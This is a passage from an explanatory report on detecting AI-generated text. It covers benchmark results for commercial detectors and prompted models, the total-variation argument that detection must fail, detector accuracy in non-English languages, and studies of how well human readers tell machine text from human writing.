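Sol, Opus 5.5 and Carbon correctly credited the person with the ideas in 97% to 98% of polished texts. The systems were less accurate when people had reworded a model's ideas. Sol identified the ideas as AI-generated in 72% of the 50 stories, the specialised detector IdeaLens in 68%, Opus in 64% and Carbon in 62%. Sol's lead over Carbon is five stories, which is too few to rank them.

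### How fast prompted models improved

Desai and colleagues also gave a smaller sample of 860 documents to 72 models released since July 2024. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right about both the prose and the ideas, and they gave the four kinds of authorship equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-5.2 reached 59% in 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 91% in November 2026. The best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 63%.

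Detection skill rose with general ability across 61 models, with a correlation of 0.94 between scores on this task and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. As far as the study reports, none of these models was trained specifically as a detector. Desai and colleagues suggest that recent models have seen a great deal of machine writing, since Pangram's classifier labels 31.1% of the tokens in a filtered sample of web text from August 2026 as AI-generated. Prompting has also become the cheaper option. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents costs $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram.

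### How far to trust the results

One of the study's authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, and both companies' systems ranked near the top. Pangram and Google also supported the research with credits and an award. The benchmarks and the prompt are public, so others can repeat the test, but the models may have seen the documents in training. To check, the researchers tested the models on 200 stories newer than their training data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. On 1,000 news articles published after every model's release, the models agreed with Pangram 93% to 98% of the time, but agreement doesn't show that either was correct.

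The study also partly repeats earlier tests with newer detectors, because its 24 benchmarks include the passages that Jabarian and Imas collected and those from Epoch AI's test. Its results are therefore less independent of earlier work than its size suggests.

Researchers at FICS (2026), a cybersecurity institute at the University of Florida, reached a far less favourable conclusion in May. They found that a simple change to the language model left commercial detectors unable to distinguish its output from human text. Patrick Traynor, a computer scientist at the university, said of the tools, "We really can't use them to adjudicate these decisions." The two studies mostly measured different things. Few of the texts in the November comparison came from anyone trying to avoid detection, while the Florida study tested deliberate evasion. Evasion lowers the true positive rate but doesn't change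 the false positive rate on ordinary human writing. A "human" verdict is therefore weak evidence about a writer with a motive to hide AI use, even when the same detector's "AI" verdicts are nearly always correct.

Detectors may still misclassify unusual human texts. *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) describes cutting Herman Melville's 1851 novel into blocks and running them through Pangram, which labelled 44% of the book as AI. This is an anecdote about one book, and the cause is unclear. Memorised text can mislead Binoculars, but Pangram does not use perplexity, so the same explanation may not apply. A false positive rate measured on essays and news may be a poor guide to how often a detector misclassifies prose that is very different from both.

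### The impossibility argument

The case that detection must fail comes from a 2023 paper by Sadasivan and colleagues. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, explain both the argument and the main reply to it, which Chakraborty had also led. The argument goes as follows:

1. A detector has only the finished text to go on. It can succeed only to the extent that the texts people write, as a population, differ from the texts a model writes.
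2. A quantity called the total variation distance measures that difference, and it sets a ceiling on the accuracy of every possible detector.
3. As language models improve, their writing becomes more like human writing, and the distance shrinks towards zero.
4. The ceiling therefore falls towards the accuracy of a coin flip.

The total variation distance (TV) between machine-generated and human text is the largest gap, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a machine-generated text belongs to the set and the probability that a human text does. If 30% of machine essays and 5% of human essays contain a certain phrase, TV is at least 0.25, and some other set may give a larger gap. TV ranges from 0, when the two populations are identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

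The texts that a detector flags are also a set. Its true positive rate minus its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed TV, whatever threshold its user chooses. On a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the detector's curve has to stay below a line that starts at TV and rises at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The area under that line gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

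If TV is 0.1, the bound is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595. Even the best detector would then rank a random machine text above a random human one less than 60% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, it could catch at most 11% of machine texts. More training data or computing power would not raise these limits, because they come from the texts.

The mathematics is sound, but the third step is a prediction about how language models will develop, which the bound does not prove. Sadasivan and colleagues did support their doubts about existing detectors with experiments in which automatic rewording sharply reduced the detectors' accuracy.

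### Why more text helps

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the bound is too pessimistic when a detector can examine more than one text. Suppose 55% of a model's posts on a social network open with a question, compared with 45% of people's posts, and the posts are otherwise alike. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1. A detector that flags every post opening with a question will catch 55% of machine posts and wrongly flag 45% of human ones. But among 100 posts from one account, about 55 will open with a question if a model wrote them and about 45 if a person did, so a threshold of 50 classifies about 84% of accounts correctly. With 400 posts per account, accuracy rises to about 98%.

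The same bound applies to a collection of n texts, with the distance between whole collections in place of the distance between single texts. As n grows, that distance approaches 1 unless people and the model write exactly alike. Chakraborty and colleagues derived how many independent texts a detector needs to reach an AUROC of ε when the distance for one text is γ:

n = Ω((1/γ²) × log(1/(1 − ε)))

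The symbol Ω means that n must grow at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Halving the distance therefore quadruples the number of texts required. The blogger davidwsilva objects that this makes the reply useless in practice, since the advantage grows only with the square root of the number of texts and each new generation of models shrinks the difference. The arithmetic supports the first half of the objection, because a gap of 50.5% against 49.5% in the example would raise the number of posts the program needs from 400 to about 40,000.

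The additional text must also come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues had in mind cases such as deciding whether a Twitter account is a bot, where hundreds of posts are available. A teacher usually has one essay to judge, and a student who generated that essay may have written all the earlier ones unaided. Ideally, the texts should also be independent, because ten posts that repeat the same joke provide little more evidence than one. A second formula, for dependent texts, therefore requires more of them.

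A longer document can also be easier to detect. A 750-word essay contains hundreds of choices of word and phrase, and slight differences between a model's choices and a person's can add up to a large difference over the whole essay. A model's essay may therefore be distinguishable from human writing even if each of its sentences looks human.

### Whether better models write more like people

The 2026 results give a lower bound on TV, because a detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate can never exceed TV. Carbon caught 97.3% of fully machine-generated texts and flagged 0.01% of English human ones, so the TV between those two collections was at least about 0.97. At that value, the upper bound on AUROC is above 0.999, which barely limits detection. Differences in subject or source between the human and machine texts may account for some of the distance, although most of the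 benchmarks pair the texts to reduce this.

Applied to OpenAI's withdrawn classifier, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.17. The low figure probably reflects the classifier, since a weak detector finds only part of the difference that exists. It is not evidence that the models of 2023 wrote more like people than those of 2026. For the same reason, the steady rise in prompted models' scores does not by itself refute the third step of the argument, which concerns how models write. The rise shows that they have become better at detecting machine-generated text.

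Evidence suggests that leading models still write differently from people. Epoch AI's detectors caught at least 99% of what three leading models of 2026 wrote from plain prompts. Desai and colleagues collected stories, news articles and op-eds by 34 models and asked other models to name the company behind each text, without a list of candidates. Fable 5.2 correctly identified the company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Opus 5.5 did so for 97.8%, including texts from two models released after it. If all three companies' models wrote almost exactly like people, they would also write almost exactly like one another, and nobody could tell them apart. But the models that identified the texts described consistent habits, such as hedged claims and aphorisms in GPT's prose and stock phrases and intensifiers in Gemini's.

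Writing habits can spread from one model to another. Fable, Opus and Google's Gemini 4 Argon attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This is consistent with reports that the two Chinese models were trained on Claude's output. There is less reason to expect a model trained on another model's writing to move towards the human average.

The blogger Goedecke thinks a recognisable "house style" may be part of why detection works despite the theoretical objection. He also points out that a person could have written anything a language model produces, so the text alone cannot prove its origin. But total variation (TV) depends on how often people and models produce a given kind of text, and a style that is merely rare among people can still separate the two well. Companies train chatbots to be useful assistants, not to reproduce the full variety of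 human writing, so a model can become far more capable without its prose coming any closer to that variety.

The distance also depends on what users ask for. When models imitated particular authors in Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught 90% of the passages with no false positives, which suggests a TV of about 0.9 or more. For scientific writing the figure was about 0.75. At 0.75 the bound allows an AUROC of up to 0.97, but no detector is guaranteed to reach it, and more effective imitation would lower the bound. A developer could also train a model specifically to write like a person, and the 2026 results don't rule out that such a model would be much harder to detect.

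The argument that detection must fail is already strong for lightly polished text. When a model changes 15 words of a 750-word essay, almost all of the prose is still the student's, and many students could have written the same words without help. Lightly polished and unaided essays therefore overlap heavily, and even a better detector cannot separate them.

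## Detector accuracy in other languages

Most research on AI detectors has focused on English. Macko and Kopal (2025) write in *CEAID* that this makes existing detectors "almost unusable for non-English languages". Whether a detector is usable in another language depends largely on its training data. A detector trained on thousands of Czech essays, each labelled human or machine, may do well in Czech. A school in Prague that buys a detector trained only on English essays has to rely on cross-lingual transfer, which means using a detector in a language for which it had no labelled training examples.

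### Eight languages in DetectRL-X

*DetectRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations. It compared 12 detectors on 3.46 million texts in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The human texts date from before 2022 and include academic papers, news, fiction, Wikipedia entries, general web pages and pages written to rank well in search engines. To make matching machine texts, a model summarized a human text in one sentence and then wrote a new text from that summary, following instructions in the same language. The four models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max, all at least a generation behind the leading models of late 2026.

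The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for machine and human text. A program that called every text human would score 33%. Wu and colleagues set each detector's threshold on training texts in two ways, once for the best overall balance of errors and once to flag 1% of human texts. They also ran a three-label test in which AI-polished text had its own label.

| Detector | Known languages | Unseen languages | Known, 1% threshold | Unseen, 1% threshold | Three labels, known | Three labels, unseen |
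|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 99.96 | 97.6 | 99.5 | 95.7 | 96.8 | 76.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 99.95 | 96.6 | 99.5 | 88.4 | 94.4 | 69.1 |
| Biscope | 92.9 | 79.9 | 83.7 | 62.1 | 70.1 | 53.5 |
| GECScore | 83.2 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 65.6 | 56.6 | 53.3 |
| Binoculars | 75.9 | 73.7 | 59.8 | 60.5 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.2 | 53.2 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 32.1 | 30.6 |

The first two are multilingual encoders that Wu and colleagues trained as classifiers. Biscope trains a small classifier on statistics from a language model, and GECScore measures how little a text changes when a model corrects its grammar. The other six detectors, all statistical, scored between 39% and 82% on known languages at the more lenient threshold.

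With two labels, mDeBERTa lost only 2.3 points in languages missing from its detection training. Its accuracy fell slightly more, to 96.0%, on genres missing from that training. But its encoder had already trained on ordinary text in about 100 languages, including all eight in the test, and the machine texts came from the same four models as in training. The result therefore supports transfer between major languages, which is easier than transfer to a language that barely appears in the encoder's pretraining data.

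English was no easier for detectors than the other languages. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores of four representative detectors on languages the detectors had been trained on, and the average was 80.5% in both English and Russian and 85.6% in Arabic. mDeBERTa scored above 99% in all eight languages.

The stricter threshold matters more to a teacher. Assuming equal numbers of human and machine texts and a false positive rate of exactly 1%, Binoculars' score of 59.8% means it caught about 30% of the machine texts. On the same assumptions, mDeBERTa caught about 92% in unseen languages and XLM-RoBERTa about 78%. But a threshold that flags 1% of human texts in the training languages may flag more or fewer in a new one. Because F1 combines both kinds of error, we can't tell from these scores how often either classifier would flag human text in an unseen language.

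When cleaning the human texts, Wu and colleagues removed those with very high perplexity and a small number with extremely low perplexity. This could also make false positives look rarer, because statistical detectors are most likely to flag human writing by mistake when its perplexity is very low.

Detectors scored higher on longer texts, especially in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. Wu and colleagues cut the texts into extracts of about 64, 128, 256 and 512 tokens. mDeBERTa's score rose from 96% on the shortest extracts to almost 100% on the longest. On short extracts, the detectors as a group scored 45% to 55% in those three languages and 55% to 65% in the others, and the gap narrowed as the extracts grew longer. Automatic paraphrasing lowered scores more than a new language did. Across all languages, it reduced mDeBERTa's score to 73.4% and Binoculars' to 53.5%.

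### AI-polished text in an unseen language

For the test with three labels, Wu and colleagues had Qwen-Max polish, expand or condense human texts. mDeBERTa had to distinguish the results from both human and fully machine-generated text. It scored 96.8% in languages it had trained on and 76.3% in unseen languages, or 59.2% in unseen languages at the strict threshold. A program that gave every text the same label would score 17%.

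The difference between human and fully generated text seems to carry over from one language to another much better than the difference between human and polished text. One possible reason is that polishing leaves fewer traces, and these may be particular words and constructions that a classifier has to learn separately in each language. Statistical detectors performed only slightly worse in unseen languages, but they performed poorly to begin with. Binoculars, for example, scored between 44% and 46%.

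These figures may still overstate the classifiers' accuracy. Qwen-Max did all the polishing, so a classifier could have learned patterns specific to that model instead of general signs of polishing. Length also matters much more here. Even mDeBERTa scored only 66% on the shortest extracts, compared with 97% on the longest. A school that lets students use AI to polish their Portuguese text but not to generate it would need this three-way distinction, which a detector not trained on Portuguese would often get wrong.

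### Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Hausa

None of the eight languages in DetectRL-X is a low-resource language. In *IndicDetect*, Devalla, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil, which use three different scripts. For each language they collected 4,000 human texts, divided equally between academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews, and 12,000 texts by GPT-4.1, Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. They trained and tested the detectors within each language, so the results show how accurate detectors can be with training data in the same language, but not whether that accuracy transfers to other languages.

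The table gives macro F1 when the training and test texts were of the same kinds.

| Detector | Hindi | Telugu | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B, trained as a classifier | 99.2 | 98.4 | 96.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Large | 96.0 | 97.7 | 94.2 |
| Binoculars | 73.3 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 64.4 | 77.9 | 81.4 |

Trained classifiers again did far better than statistical detectors. The classifier built on Qwen, an open language model from Alibaba, had the best figures in the table but did poorly on texts unlike its training data. When Devalla and colleagues trained it on one genre and tested it on the other three, its score fell to between 55% and 58%. XLM-RoBERTa Large stayed above 95% in all three languages.

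Devalla and colleagues also altered the machine texts, for example by misspelling words, adding spaces or translating them into Chinese and back. On altered Hindi texts, XLM-RoBERTa Large had an AUROC of 99.4% but an F1 of only 61.3%. It still scored almost every machine text higher than almost every human one, but the alterations had lowered the machine texts' scores so much that many fell below the detection threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them, but someone checking real essays would have no way of knowing to lower it.

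Devalla and colleagues found that fixed prompts led models to begin nearly all their Telugu academic texts with almost the same sentence. A classifier could have learned to recognise that sentence, which would have made the test easier. The researchers therefore took four keywords from each human text and asked the models to write a text based on them. They controlled the human texts less well, limiting only the Tamil ones to writing from before 2022. Some of the Hindi and Telugu "human" texts may therefore contain AI writing, which would make the results less reliable.

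Hausa has over 100 million speakers, most of them in northern Nigeria and Niger, but little digital text for training language models. In *Who Wrote This? Identifying Machine vs Human-Generated Text in Hausa*, Sani, Soy and colleagues (2025) built what they describe as the first large-scale detector of machine-generated Hausa text. They collected 2,586 articles from seven news outlets and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write an article of similar length for each headline. They then trained four language models, all previously trained on some text in African languages, to tell the two sets apart. The best, AfroXLMR, was 99.23% accurate, and the weakest was 96.72% accurate.

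All four published accuracies are consistent with a test set of 518 articles, a tenth of the collection. If the test set was that size, AfroXLMR made four mistakes, and its true error rate on such articles could be between about 0.2% and 2%. The study shows that a few thousand labelled articles can be enough to train an accurate classifier in a language with few digital resources. But it covered only one generating model and one kind of writing, and Sani and colleagues did not test the classifier on Hausa essays or on articles by other models.

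### Transfer in Central Europe

Macko and Kopal tested transfer more directly. They used news articles and social media posts in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian, with machine texts by eight older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They trained four language models as classifiers on every combination of the languages other than Slovak and Slovenian. Each training set had 3,944 texts, regardless of how many languages it covered.

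This table shows the average AUROC of the four classifiers on the two languages missing from training.

| Training language | Slovak | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | 0.960 | 0.941 |
| German | 0.959 | 0.934 |
| Polish | 0.958 | 0.945 |
| Croatian | 0.942 | 0.859 |
| Hungarian | 0.934 | 0.910 |
| All five | 0.969 | 0.941 |

Detectors generally transferred well between languages, but similarity between languages was a poor predictor of how well. Croatian and Slovenian are neighbouring Slavic languages, yet training on Croatian gave the worst results in Slovenian. Training on German, from a different branch of Indo-European, worked almost as well for Slovak as training on Czech. Macko and Kopal recommend training on at least two languages, ideally from different families. The benefit was modest, since only about three points separated the best combination from the worst across all seven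 test languages, and most differences between combinations were not statistically significant.

The "almost unusable" verdict applies to the three detectors used as downloaded, without further training. Their overall AUROCs were 0.67, 0.65 and 0.56, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Statistical detectors did better, with 0.79 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.77 for Binoculars, both using a multilingual scoring model. The best of the trained classifiers reached 0.98.

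For statistical detectors, the model that wrote the text mattered much more than the language. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC varied only from 0.76 to 0.82 between languages, but from 0.63 on text by Mistral to 0.97 on text by Llama 2. If tested on only one model's text, it could have looked anywhere from nearly useless to excellent in Central European languages, depending on the model. Social media posts were harder than news for the trained classifiers, whose best AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.951.

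Macko and Kopal cite two earlier studies that tried to get around the problem by translating Czech and Slovak texts into English first, which made a multilingual detector less accurate.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) tested methods on identifying a text's source, which is harder than deciding whether a human or a machine wrote it. With the larger training set, XLM-RoBERTa scored a macro F1 of 0.92 when trained on English and tested on German, but 0.67 when trained on German and tested on English. The German-to-English score was 0.42 with less training data. Statistical methods scored close to zero in most language pairs, so the signals they use to distinguish between models seem largely language-specific.

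### New languages or new sources

*GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition, organised for the COLING 2025 conference and held in late 2024, that tested detectors on a much more varied collection of texts. The organisers gave all teams the same training data and then released 151,425 test texts in 15 languages. Six of these languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Norwegian and Vietnamese) were not in the earlier data, and most of the test texts came from new sources.

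The organisers' own detector, based on XLM-RoBERTa, had an accuracy of 95.2% on texts like those in its training data and 74.7% on the final test, which included new languages. In the competition's English-only task, the accuracy of the organisers' detector fell by a similar amount, from 96.2% to 74.9%. New sources are therefore a more likely cause of most of the loss than new languages, although the two tests used different texts and the comparison can't rule out some effect of language. The winning teams had macro F1 scores of 83.1% in the English task and 79.2% in the multilingual task.

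An intermediate test in the same competition used *MULTITuDE* (Macko, Moro and colleagues, 2023), a collection of 74,081 news texts in 11 languages, about 89% of them machine-generated. The organisers' detector was 84.7% accurate, below the roughly 89% it would have reached by labelling every text machine-generated.

In *Crafting Tomorrow's Headlines* (2024), a study of news in English, Turkish, Hungarian and Persian, XLM-RoBERTa did best on articles like those it had trained on. It was less accurate in several tests on articles generated by models that weren't in its training data.

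Quaremba and colleagues separated the effect of language from that of the task more clearly. They had six models do four editing tasks on Wikipedia text in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese, and trained detectors for each task in each language. The table shows the mDeBERTa detector's percentage accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine texts.

| Task given to the model | English | Portuguese | Vietnamese |
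|---|---|---|---|
| Write a section's opening paragraph | 89.0 | 83.8 | 86.3 |
| Continue a person's paragraph | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.4 |
| Summarise an article | 90.4 | 92.5 | 89.3 |
| Reword a biased sentence neutrally | 63.4 | 68.2 | 66.2 |

Accuracy differed by at most about five points between languages, but by 23 to 27 points between summaries and reworded sentences. Length explains part of the gap between tasks, since accuracy on the English rewording task rose to 80.6% when the model reworded whole paragraphs. Binoculars did slightly better in Vietnamese than in English on all four tasks, but it didn't reach 70% on any of them.

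The kind of machine text in the training data had an even larger effect. Quaremba and colleagues trained mDeBERTa on English articles that GPT-4o had written from a simple request for a Wikipedia article. It classified other articles of that kind perfectly, but its accuracy on the editing tasks was 50.2%, about chance. Its decisions depended heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#". When trained on the editing tasks instead, it classified the simple articles with 92.8% accuracy. A vendor that trains only on text from simple requests could therefore report excellent results in 20 languages and still miss much of what editors produce with AI.

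### Shuffling sentences

A detector might not need training in each language if it relied on how models build a text rather than on their choice of words. In *Luminol-AIDetect*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) look for such a signal by changing the order of a text. They reason that this should disrupt machine text more than human text, because a model makes each sentence follow smoothly from what comes before, while people vary more from sentence to sentence.

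Their detector works in four steps:

1. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, leaving the paragraphs in order. If the text is a single sentence, it shuffles the words.
2. GPT-Neo, a small open language model, computes the perplexity of the original and of the shuffled version.
3. The detector compares the two values in several ways, including their difference and their ratio.
4. For each comparison, it checks how common such a value is among known machine texts and among known human texts. Each comparison then counts as one vote, and the majority decides.

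In English test texts, shuffling typically multiplied the perplexity of machine text by four or five, but that of human text by only 1.2 to 1.6. La Cava and Tagarelli fit one curve to these ratios for known machine texts and another for human texts. Suppose a text's perplexity rises from 8 to 36, a ratio of 4.5. If the height of the machine curve at 4.5 is 0.20 and that of the human curve is 0.02, the estimated probability of machine authorship is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, and this comparison counts as a vote for "machine".

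La Cava and Tagarelli fitted the curves only to English news, then tested the detector on news in 18 languages from a later version of MULTITuDE. GPT-3.5 wrote all the machine-generated articles. The table shows the percentage of these articles that each detector missed.

| Language | Luminol-AIDetect | Binoculars | Fast-DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Spanish | 0.7 | 24.3 | 28.3 |
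| German | 2.7 | 75.7 | 46.0 |
| Chinese | 12.9 | 50.8 | 68.1 |
| Hungarian | 21.3 | 100 | 68.3 |
| Slovenian | 51.3 | 100 | 81.3 |
| Russian | 0 | 100 | 38.3 |
| Arabic | 0 | 100 | 88.7 |
| Average of all 18 | 8.7 | 82.3 | 58.0 |

Binoculars detected almost all machine-generated text in English but none in Arabic, Russian, Hungarian or Slovenian. Its false positive rate on human articles averaged 0.2% and did not exceed 1.3% in any language. Fast-DetectGPT's averaged 0.9%. In this test, then, the detectors failed outside English by missing machine text. Both would be useless to a news site looking for generated articles in Arabic, but they would wrongly flag few articles written by journalists.

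A threshold suited to English could produce this pattern even if a detector still ranked the texts fairly well. Macko and Kopal's results suggest that the threshold is part of the explanation. On Czech news from the same collection, they found an AUROC of 0.88 for Binoculars, which missed every machine-generated Czech article in La Cava and Tagarelli's test. But Macko and Kopal also gave Binoculars a multilingual scoring model and included articles generated by more models.

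Luminol-AIDetect's own figures need more caution. Its average false positive rate was zero to three decimal places, but La Cava and Tagarelli tuned one group of settings for the fewest false positives and another for the fewest misses, choosing both by their results across the test languages. A user has to pick one group, so may not be able to get both the false positive rate of zero and the miss rate of 8.7%. The settings for few false positives also exclude values that fit neither curve, which can leave a text without a verdict. When the older GPT-2 replaced GPT-Neo as the scoring model, the average false positive rate across the 18 languages was 6.1%. Even with GPT-Neo, the detector missed half of the Slovenian machine articles, so the effect of shuffling is not equally strong in every language.

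### Comparable texts and commercial detectors

Kirichenko found with Russian texts that a classifier can score well just by learning where texts came from. The risk may be greater in languages with fewer digital texts, because researchers have fewer collections to choose from. For example, part of the Hindi creative writing in IndicDetect came from PDFs of poetry books, and the Hausa articles came from web pages from which Sani and colleagues had to remove duplicates, English passages and markup. A classifier could use traces of a PDF or a web page to recognise human text without learning anything about how people write Hindi or Hausa.

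Matching each machine text to a human one reduces this problem. Wu and colleagues matched texts by summary, Devalla and colleagues by keywords, and Sani and colleagues by headline and length. All three methods make the subjects similar, but only the human texts have been edited, scanned or published on the web.

Tests can also be easier in one language than in another. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) covers the related task of telling human translations from automatic ones. Its English and Spanish tests include output from a translation program that was absent from the training data, but its Swahili and Afrikaans tests do not. A high score in Swahili would therefore be weaker evidence than the same score in Spanish.

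DetectRL-X, IndicDetect, CEAID, TSM-Bench, the Hausa study and the test of Luminol-AIDetect all used research detectors or open models. None of them tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai or Turnitin, so they can't show how often those products would wrongly flag an essay in Czech or Tamil. They also did not test the language models that did well on English when Desai and colleagues prompted them in November 2026.

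The November comparison gives only a rough indication of Pangram's accuracy in other languages. All the human texts that Pangram wrongly flagged were among the 2,002 that the researchers had set aside for suspected machine translation. Allowing for rounding, it flagged between 6 and 17 of these, or 0.3% to 0.8%. That is low, but it is not a false positive rate for any particular language, because the set-aside group included texts in several languages as well as possible translations into English.

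Vendors could publish the false positive rate for each language they support, along with the number and kind of human-written texts used to measure it. A school can also do a basic check by running the detector on essays written in its own language before ChatGPT was released. If the detector flags none of 300 such essays, its false positive rate on similar writing is probably below 1%. If it flags 15, the rate is probably between 3% and 8%, regardless of how the detector performs in English.

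## How well human readers can tell

Most people cannot reliably recognise machine-generated text. Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found this before ChatGPT existed, in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*. They paid 780 people in the United States to judge five English passages each, a little over 100 words long, from stories, local news or recipes. Readers who had to tell GPT-2's text from human text were right 57.9% of the time. For readers given text from GPT-3, a much larger successor, accuracy was 49.9%, no better than chance. The GPT-3 group called about a third of the machine passages machine-generated, and about a third of the human passages too. Yet about half of their answers were "definitely" rather than "possibly".

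In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) got the same result with self-descriptions for job, dating and home-rental sites. They ran six experiments with 4,600 participants. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, and a bonus for correct answers made almost no difference.

Readers of German and Chinese also struggle to identify machine-generated text. *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert et al., 2023) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the United States, Germany and China in the summer of 2022. Some of them rated 30 short news texts in their own language, half of them written by GPT-3. Average accuracy on text did not exceed 60% in any country, and participants in all three took most items to be human. The one difference between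 countries, according to a later Czech study, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, was that German participants were less likely than Americans to mistake machine text for human text. Frank and colleagues attributed this to the smaller amount of German text available for training.

### Recent studies of untrained readers

*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, April 2026) again found that readers could not distinguish human from machine-generated news texts. The study collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who rated texts on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine texts did not differ significantly, and none of the six language models stood out. The newest model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and three were small open models.

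The sample size makes this evidence look stronger than it is. About 98% of the texts were machine-generated, so if the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 of them concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The published numbers also conflict. Loth and colleagues state that every participant judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the reported total. They also report that people who knew more about fake news were more accurate, but when nearly every text is machine-generated, a reader can score well just by labelling most texts that way.

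*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 on text, images and voices. Of 24 estimates of accuracy on text, only two were clearly above chance. In one, 576 Hungarian readers correctly identified the author of Hungarian narratives 66% of the time. In the other, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be a person or a chatbot. They were right 85% of the time when researchers had warned them about the chatbot and 52% of the time otherwise.

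Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size, however many texts each one judged, so "not clearly above chance" doesn't always mean that readers were guessing. For example, two people who rated application statements for a physical therapy programme identified the AI-generated ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but a sample of two is too small for even that result to count as clearly above chance.

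The review suggests that knowing a subject well is not enough to identify machine-generated text reliably. Experienced surgeons who read full-length manuscripts in their own field identified the author 54% of the time, and readers on a medical school's admissions committee were right about 56% of personal statements. In another study, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of machine-generated excerpts that resembled German theses and 64% of human ones, so they would have wrongly flagged the other 36% of human excerpts.

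### Misleading cues

Readers in these experiments usually had reasons for their answers, but many of the reasons were wrong. Clark and colleagues analysed 150 explanations from people who had judged GPT-3's text. Comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. Participants disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a machine or a person.

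Jakesch and colleagues measured which features of a profile influenced readers and compared them with those that actually distinguished the two kinds of profile.

| Feature of the profile | Odds that readers judged it AI | Odds that it was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetition | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical mistakes | 5% higher | 15% lower |
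| Long words or rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person speech or family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Readers were right that nonsense and repetition suggest machine-generated text, although they gave repetition too little weight. A simple rule using only these two features would have been correct 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the readers. The profiles therefore contained some usable evidence, but the readers' other beliefs cancelled out its benefit.

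Mistaken beliefs that many people share are also easy to exploit. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, then used it to select machine-generated ones, which did not require a better language model. Readers judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, but only 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

Readability misled the Czech participants in a similar way. They found the machine text easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. They also expected machine text to sound formal and carefully prepared, like an administrative document. This helped when the machine text was formal, but chatbots can also write dialogue, and many people write formally.

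### Learning from feedback

Training and feedback, which might correct readers' wrong beliefs, did little to improve their accuracy. Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 people. Some received written advice on which features to look for, some practised on three single passages with the answers explained, and others practised on pairs of passages. Practice on single passages worked best, but it raised accuracy only to 55%, mostly through better results on stories. In the experiments on profiles, participants who were told after each answer whether they were right still scored only 51.2%.

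*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* had a more encouraging result. In early 2025, 254 native Czech speakers each judged 17 pairs of texts of about 100 words. The human text in each pair came from a varied collection of Czech writing. For the other text, GPT-4o was given the preceding 500 words of the same document and continued it in the same style, so part of the task was to notice how the continuation went wrong. In one continuation, the narrator is a mushroom expert who describes loving mushrooms and their smell, shape and colours, and continues in this way for several more sentences.

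Participants who saw the correct answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who did not. The first group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, although no one told them what to look for. The other group did not improve.

Feedback also made people's confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Without it, participants who gave the highest confidence rating were wrong more often than right, and some people were wrong almost every time, probably because they stuck to a bad rule. With feedback, highly confident answers were usually correct. Teachers rarely get such feedback, because when a student denies using AI, the teacher may never find out whether the denial is true.

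It is unclear why feedback helped in Czech and not with the English profiles. The Czech readers had two texts to compare, and GPT-4o's continuations may have contained more obvious faults than the profiles did. Even the improved score of 65% on pairs is low for practical purposes, and in the standard model of such judgements it corresponds to about 61% on single texts.

### Readers who work with AI text

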